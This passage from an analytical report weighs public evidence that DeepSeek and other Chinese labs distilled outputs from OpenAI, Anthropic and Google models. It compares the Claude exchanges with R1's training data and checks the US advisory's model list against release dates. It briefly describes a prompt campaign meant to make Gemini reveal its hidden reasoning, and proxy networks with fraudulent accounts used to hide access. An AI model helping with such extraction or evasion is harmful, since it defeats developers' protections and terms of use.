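Anthropic did not publish the metadata or explain which part of it identified the researchers. A proxy might hide a customer's internet address but pass on other clues, such as a user name that a laboratory's software attaches to every request, whichever account it uses. OpenAI could have identified DeepSeek employees behind third-party routers in a similar way.

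Anthropic had better evidence of training in MiniMax's case. It detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. For DeepSeek, it gave no dates and named no model trained on the outputs. Its evidence about DeepSeek therefore covers only the collection of material that would be useful for training.

Anthropic also had an interest, as a competitor and a supporter of restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. It argued that the three laboratories' rapid progress should not count against those restrictions because it depended "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. In DeepSeek's case, 150,000 exchanges are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

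### 150,000 exchanges compared with R1's training data

DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples. The number of Claude exchanges is about 19% of that, but the comparison changes a good deal with the use DeepSeek made of them:

| Possible use of 150,000 exchanges | Comparable data for R1 | Exchanges as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning examples of all kinds | About 800,000 | 19% |
| Reasoning examples only | About 600,000 | 25% |
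| Readable starter examples | Several thousand | Many times as many |
| Comparisons to train a reward model | At least 264,000 | At most 57% |

These percentages assume that DeepSeek used every exchange for one purpose and kept every answer. Anthropic described at least three purposes, and if DeepSeek discarded half the answers as wrong or badly written, the remaining 75,000 would be 9% of the size of R1's fine-tuning set. But Anthropic could count only the exchanges it had detected and attributed to DeepSeek, so the true number may be higher.

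The comparison shows that the collection was too small to replace a training set like R1's but large enough to supply starter examples or much of the grading for a reward model.

The comparison is not direct evidence of how DeepSeek trained R1, because the exchanges were with Claude rather than OpenAI's models and probably took place after DeepSeek trained R1. The earliest Claude model that the US agencies listed in connection with DeepSeek, Claude 3.7, was released in February 2025, a month after R1.

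### Google's report

Google Threat Intelligence Group published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on 12 February 2026, the day OpenAI sent its memo. The report's section on distillation does not name DeepSeek or any other company or country. Google attributed the distillation attempts to researchers and private companies around the world. In a shorter summary, Google (2026) called the practice a type of corporate espionage.

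Elsewhere in the report, Google named hacking groups it linked to China, so it wasn't generally reluctant to accuse Chinese actors. It may not have known who was behind the distillation, or may have seen legal risks in naming a company.

Google described only one case in detail, which involved more than 100,000 prompts. The attackers tried to make Gemini output its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. One instruction told Gemini to keep its "thinking content" in the same language as the user's question. Google concluded from the range of questions that the attackers wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It said its systems had recognised the attack in real time and protected the full reasoning.

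A Chinese laboratory might want such data, but so might one in South Korea or Brazil. The case still makes one part of OpenAI's 2025 letter more believable, since it shows that somebody was willing to send a very large number of prompts to extract hidden reasoning. Lawfare, which publishes analysis of national security law, later correctly listed Google with OpenAI and Anthropic as a victim of distillation, but Google's report does not make the company a third accuser of DeepSeek.

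### The agencies' claim about R1

The White House made its first major statement on the subject in April. It said the US government "has information indicating" that foreign entities, mainly in China, were conducting industrial-scale distillation campaigns, according to PC Gamer. The information could have come from American intelligence or from what OpenAI and Anthropic had reported. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that both companies had already accused Chinese firms, including DeepSeek.

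On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a much more detailed advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused six Chinese companies of making distillation the "critical core" of their AI development. They wrote that DeepSeek's organised campaign had begun by late 2024 and was meant to produce synthetic data for training models, "including R1".

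The agencies stated that claim as fact, but OpenAI had not made it in the published part of its 2025 letter or in the quoted passages of its 2026 memo.

They also listed 12 American models that they said DeepSeek had distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Most of these models did not exist when DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025.

| Models on the agencies' list | Release | Available for the original R1? |
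|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" | Unclear, since OpenAI used neither exact name | Perhaps the first, if it means GPT-4o mini |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
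| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

At least eight of the 12 therefore came out too late to help with the original R1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period the agencies gave. The advisory may be careless about dates, or "R1 and V3" may include the updated versions DeepSeek released during 2025. The Gemini previews would fit R1-0528, the May update whose vocabulary Sam Paech had found similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Paech's finding could support the advisory's account, but it had been public for more than a year, so the agencies may have known about it.

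The list does not include OpenAI's o1, the model people most often suspected DeepSeek of copying. The agencies may have listed only the models for which they had evidence, so the omission does not rule out that DeepSeek copied o1. But if they had seen DeepSeek extract o1's hidden reasoning, they would have had good reason to mention it.

Of the models on the list, DeepSeek could have used only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly one smaller model for the original R1. These were ordinary chat models. DeepSeek could have had them write general answers, rewrite examples, grade responses or explain their work, but they could not have supplied o1's chains of thought.

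### The $5.6 million figure

The agencies said DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the "true cost" of data acquired by distillation. The figure was incomplete, but it was for V3, which came out in December 2024, before Claude 3.7 and GPT-5. Data from those two models could not have been part of V3's cost.

Buying the data would not have cost much by comparison. The agencies wrote that the six companies together had extracted "billions of tokens". At $60 per million output tokens, the price OpenAI charged for o1, 10 billion tokens would cost $600,000, or about 11% of $5.6 million. Resellers often charged less. The agencies may instead have meant what American companies had spent to build models that could produce such data. That sum is much larger, but it isn't normally part of what a customer pays, and it would not show how much DeepSeek had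 saved.

### Old and new evidence in the advisory

Some of the advisory closely follows what the companies had already published. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the agencies cited industry disclosures about proxy networks with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. The agencies also repeated that MiniMax had redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours, a detail from Anthropic's February account. Their claims about DeepSeek can be compared with earlier statements in the same way:

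| Claim about DeepSeek | Earlier public source | What the agencies added |
|---|---|---|
| The campaign began by late 2024 | Bloomberg's sources, on activity in autumn 2024 | A firm statement that DeepSeek was responsible |
| Prompts asked models to narrate their reasoning | Anthropic | No clear addition |
| Requests went through intermediaries | OpenAI's 2026 memo | More detail on how such services work |
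| DeepSeek distilled 12 named models | Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had given such a list | The list, with no stated source |
| DeepSeek sought skills such as legal work and creative writing | Anthropic had described other tasks | The list, with no stated source |
| The outputs helped train R1 | The House China committee, which called this "highly likely" | Certainty, but no published evidence |

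The lists of models and skills are the most likely to contain new government evidence. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and the FBI can investigate American resellers, so either might have information that no AI company could get. American companies could also have privately given the agencies more detail than they had published. The only footnote in the advisory's section on DeepSeek cites DeepSeek's own report on V3.

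The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese government's role, writing that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stressed that being aware of the campaigns is not the same as directing them, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence that the state had directed or coordinated the companies. The agencies' unqualified statement about R1 is more striking by comparison. They may have had strong classified grounds for it, but they gave the public no way to judge them.

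### The House committees' joint report

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee published their joint report on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation. They mainly wanted to know why American businesses used Chinese models. They obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. None of these companies would have been able to see DeepSeek's requests to OpenAI.

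The committees also consulted leading AI developers and received classified briefings, so they may have learned something new about distillation. The report has a classified annex. In the public foreword, however, the chairmen credited "Federal investigations" with the finding that major Chinese developers had harvested American models' outputs, and they listed the September advisory among the committees' sources.

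One of the report's main findings is that much of China's apparent progress "rests on" abilities extracted from American models. This claim is about China's AI industry as a whole. It strengthens the accusation against DeepSeek only if the committees had evidence about DeepSeek beyond what the companies and agencies had given them, and their publicly listed sources do not show that they did.

### China's replies

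Few of the responses from Chinese officials dealt with what DeepSeek's employees had done. In April, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The day after the September advisory came out, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and said China's progress came from technological self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Mao also said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026).

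The same day, China's commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers around the world use to let models learn from one another (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It called the American complaint a double standard and promised countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In July, the ministry had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models.

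The agencies had themselves accepted that distillation can be legitimate. Like the Fudan centre's objection in May, the ministry's argument doesn't address the false accounts, hidden identities and broken terms of use. The comparison with American companies is weak in DeepSeek's case because R1's licence allows other developers to train on its outputs, while OpenAI's terms forbid what OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of doing.

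Chen and Li, writing for a state-run newspaper, also objected that the advisory contained no evidence. This is a little too strong, since the advisory listed models and methods, and readers can check parts of that list. But the agencies published no account records, prompts or internal documents from DeepSeek, and comparing the list with release dates makes their claim about R1 less convincing.

Chinese officials had been somewhat more flexible in private. American and Chinese regulators discussed distillation in Chengdu in July 2026, according to a Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique but said it was open to acting where the conduct amounted to intellectual property theft. It made no concrete commitments. The Next Web reported that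 neither DeepSeek nor the other five companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory.

### One factor among several

The American official who described the Chengdu talks said Washington believed industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, telling Reuters that distillation was only one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design, AsiaOne reported.

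Both sides' sources had a stake in the dispute. The American official was explaining a government complaint, and people close to Chinese developers have reason to credit the developers' own work. Still, the view of those close to the developers fits better with the large gains DeepSeek reported from reinforcement learning.

One example in the joint report does not fit easily with the stronger American view. An American developer found that a new model from Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.AI, could build cyber exploits at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had not made Mythos Preview generally available, so outsiders could not simply have opened accounts and collected its answers. Zhipu could still have learned from other American models, but it probably also needed to do substantial work of its own.

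Reuters also examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. It found that Chinese researchers and companies openly used American models to write training examples. Beijing encouraged distillation in general, but the government documents Reuters reviewed did not instruct companies to distil American models. The widespread use of distillation makes it more plausible that DeepSeek would use it too, but is only background evidence about any one company.

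### How far this supports OpenAI

Anthropic provides the best support for OpenAI's 2026 memo. Citing its own records, it reported that DeepSeek researchers used coordinated accounts to collect reasoning and grades from Claude, and that Chinese laboratories used proxy services to hide their access. OpenAI had alleged similar behaviour by DeepSeek employees. If Anthropic is right, DeepSeek is unlikely to have targeted Claude but ignored OpenAI's better-known models.

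The two accounts may not be entirely independent. Anthropic said that in some cases other companies had corroborated its attributions after seeing the same actors on their own platforms. It didn't say whether these cases included DeepSeek or whether OpenAI was one of the companies. If one company simply adopted the other's identification of DeepSeek, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. Anthropic said it had traced accounts to particular researchers, which suggests that it did at least some of the work itself.

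The agencies drew partly on the companies' disclosures, and the House committees then drew on the agencies. Treating OpenAI, Anthropic, the advisory and the joint report as four independent sources would therefore count some of the same evidence more than once. The agencies may have had their own intelligence about DeepSeek, but the public documents don't show which claims came from it.

Support for the memo also does not extend to the claim that DeepSeek built the original R1 from OpenAI's outputs. Anthropic did not mention R1, Google did not mention DeepSeek, and the agencies gave no evidence for their statement about R1 beyond a list of models, most of them later than R1.

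Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University provided the clearest example of o1's answers reaching a Chinese training set before R1. In a November 2024 paper, they described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1, translating them and assembling 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model, according to AsiaOne. This happened within three months of o1's release, even though OpenAI excluded China from its services. DeepSeek could have collected such answers in time for R1, but the paper is not evidence that it did.
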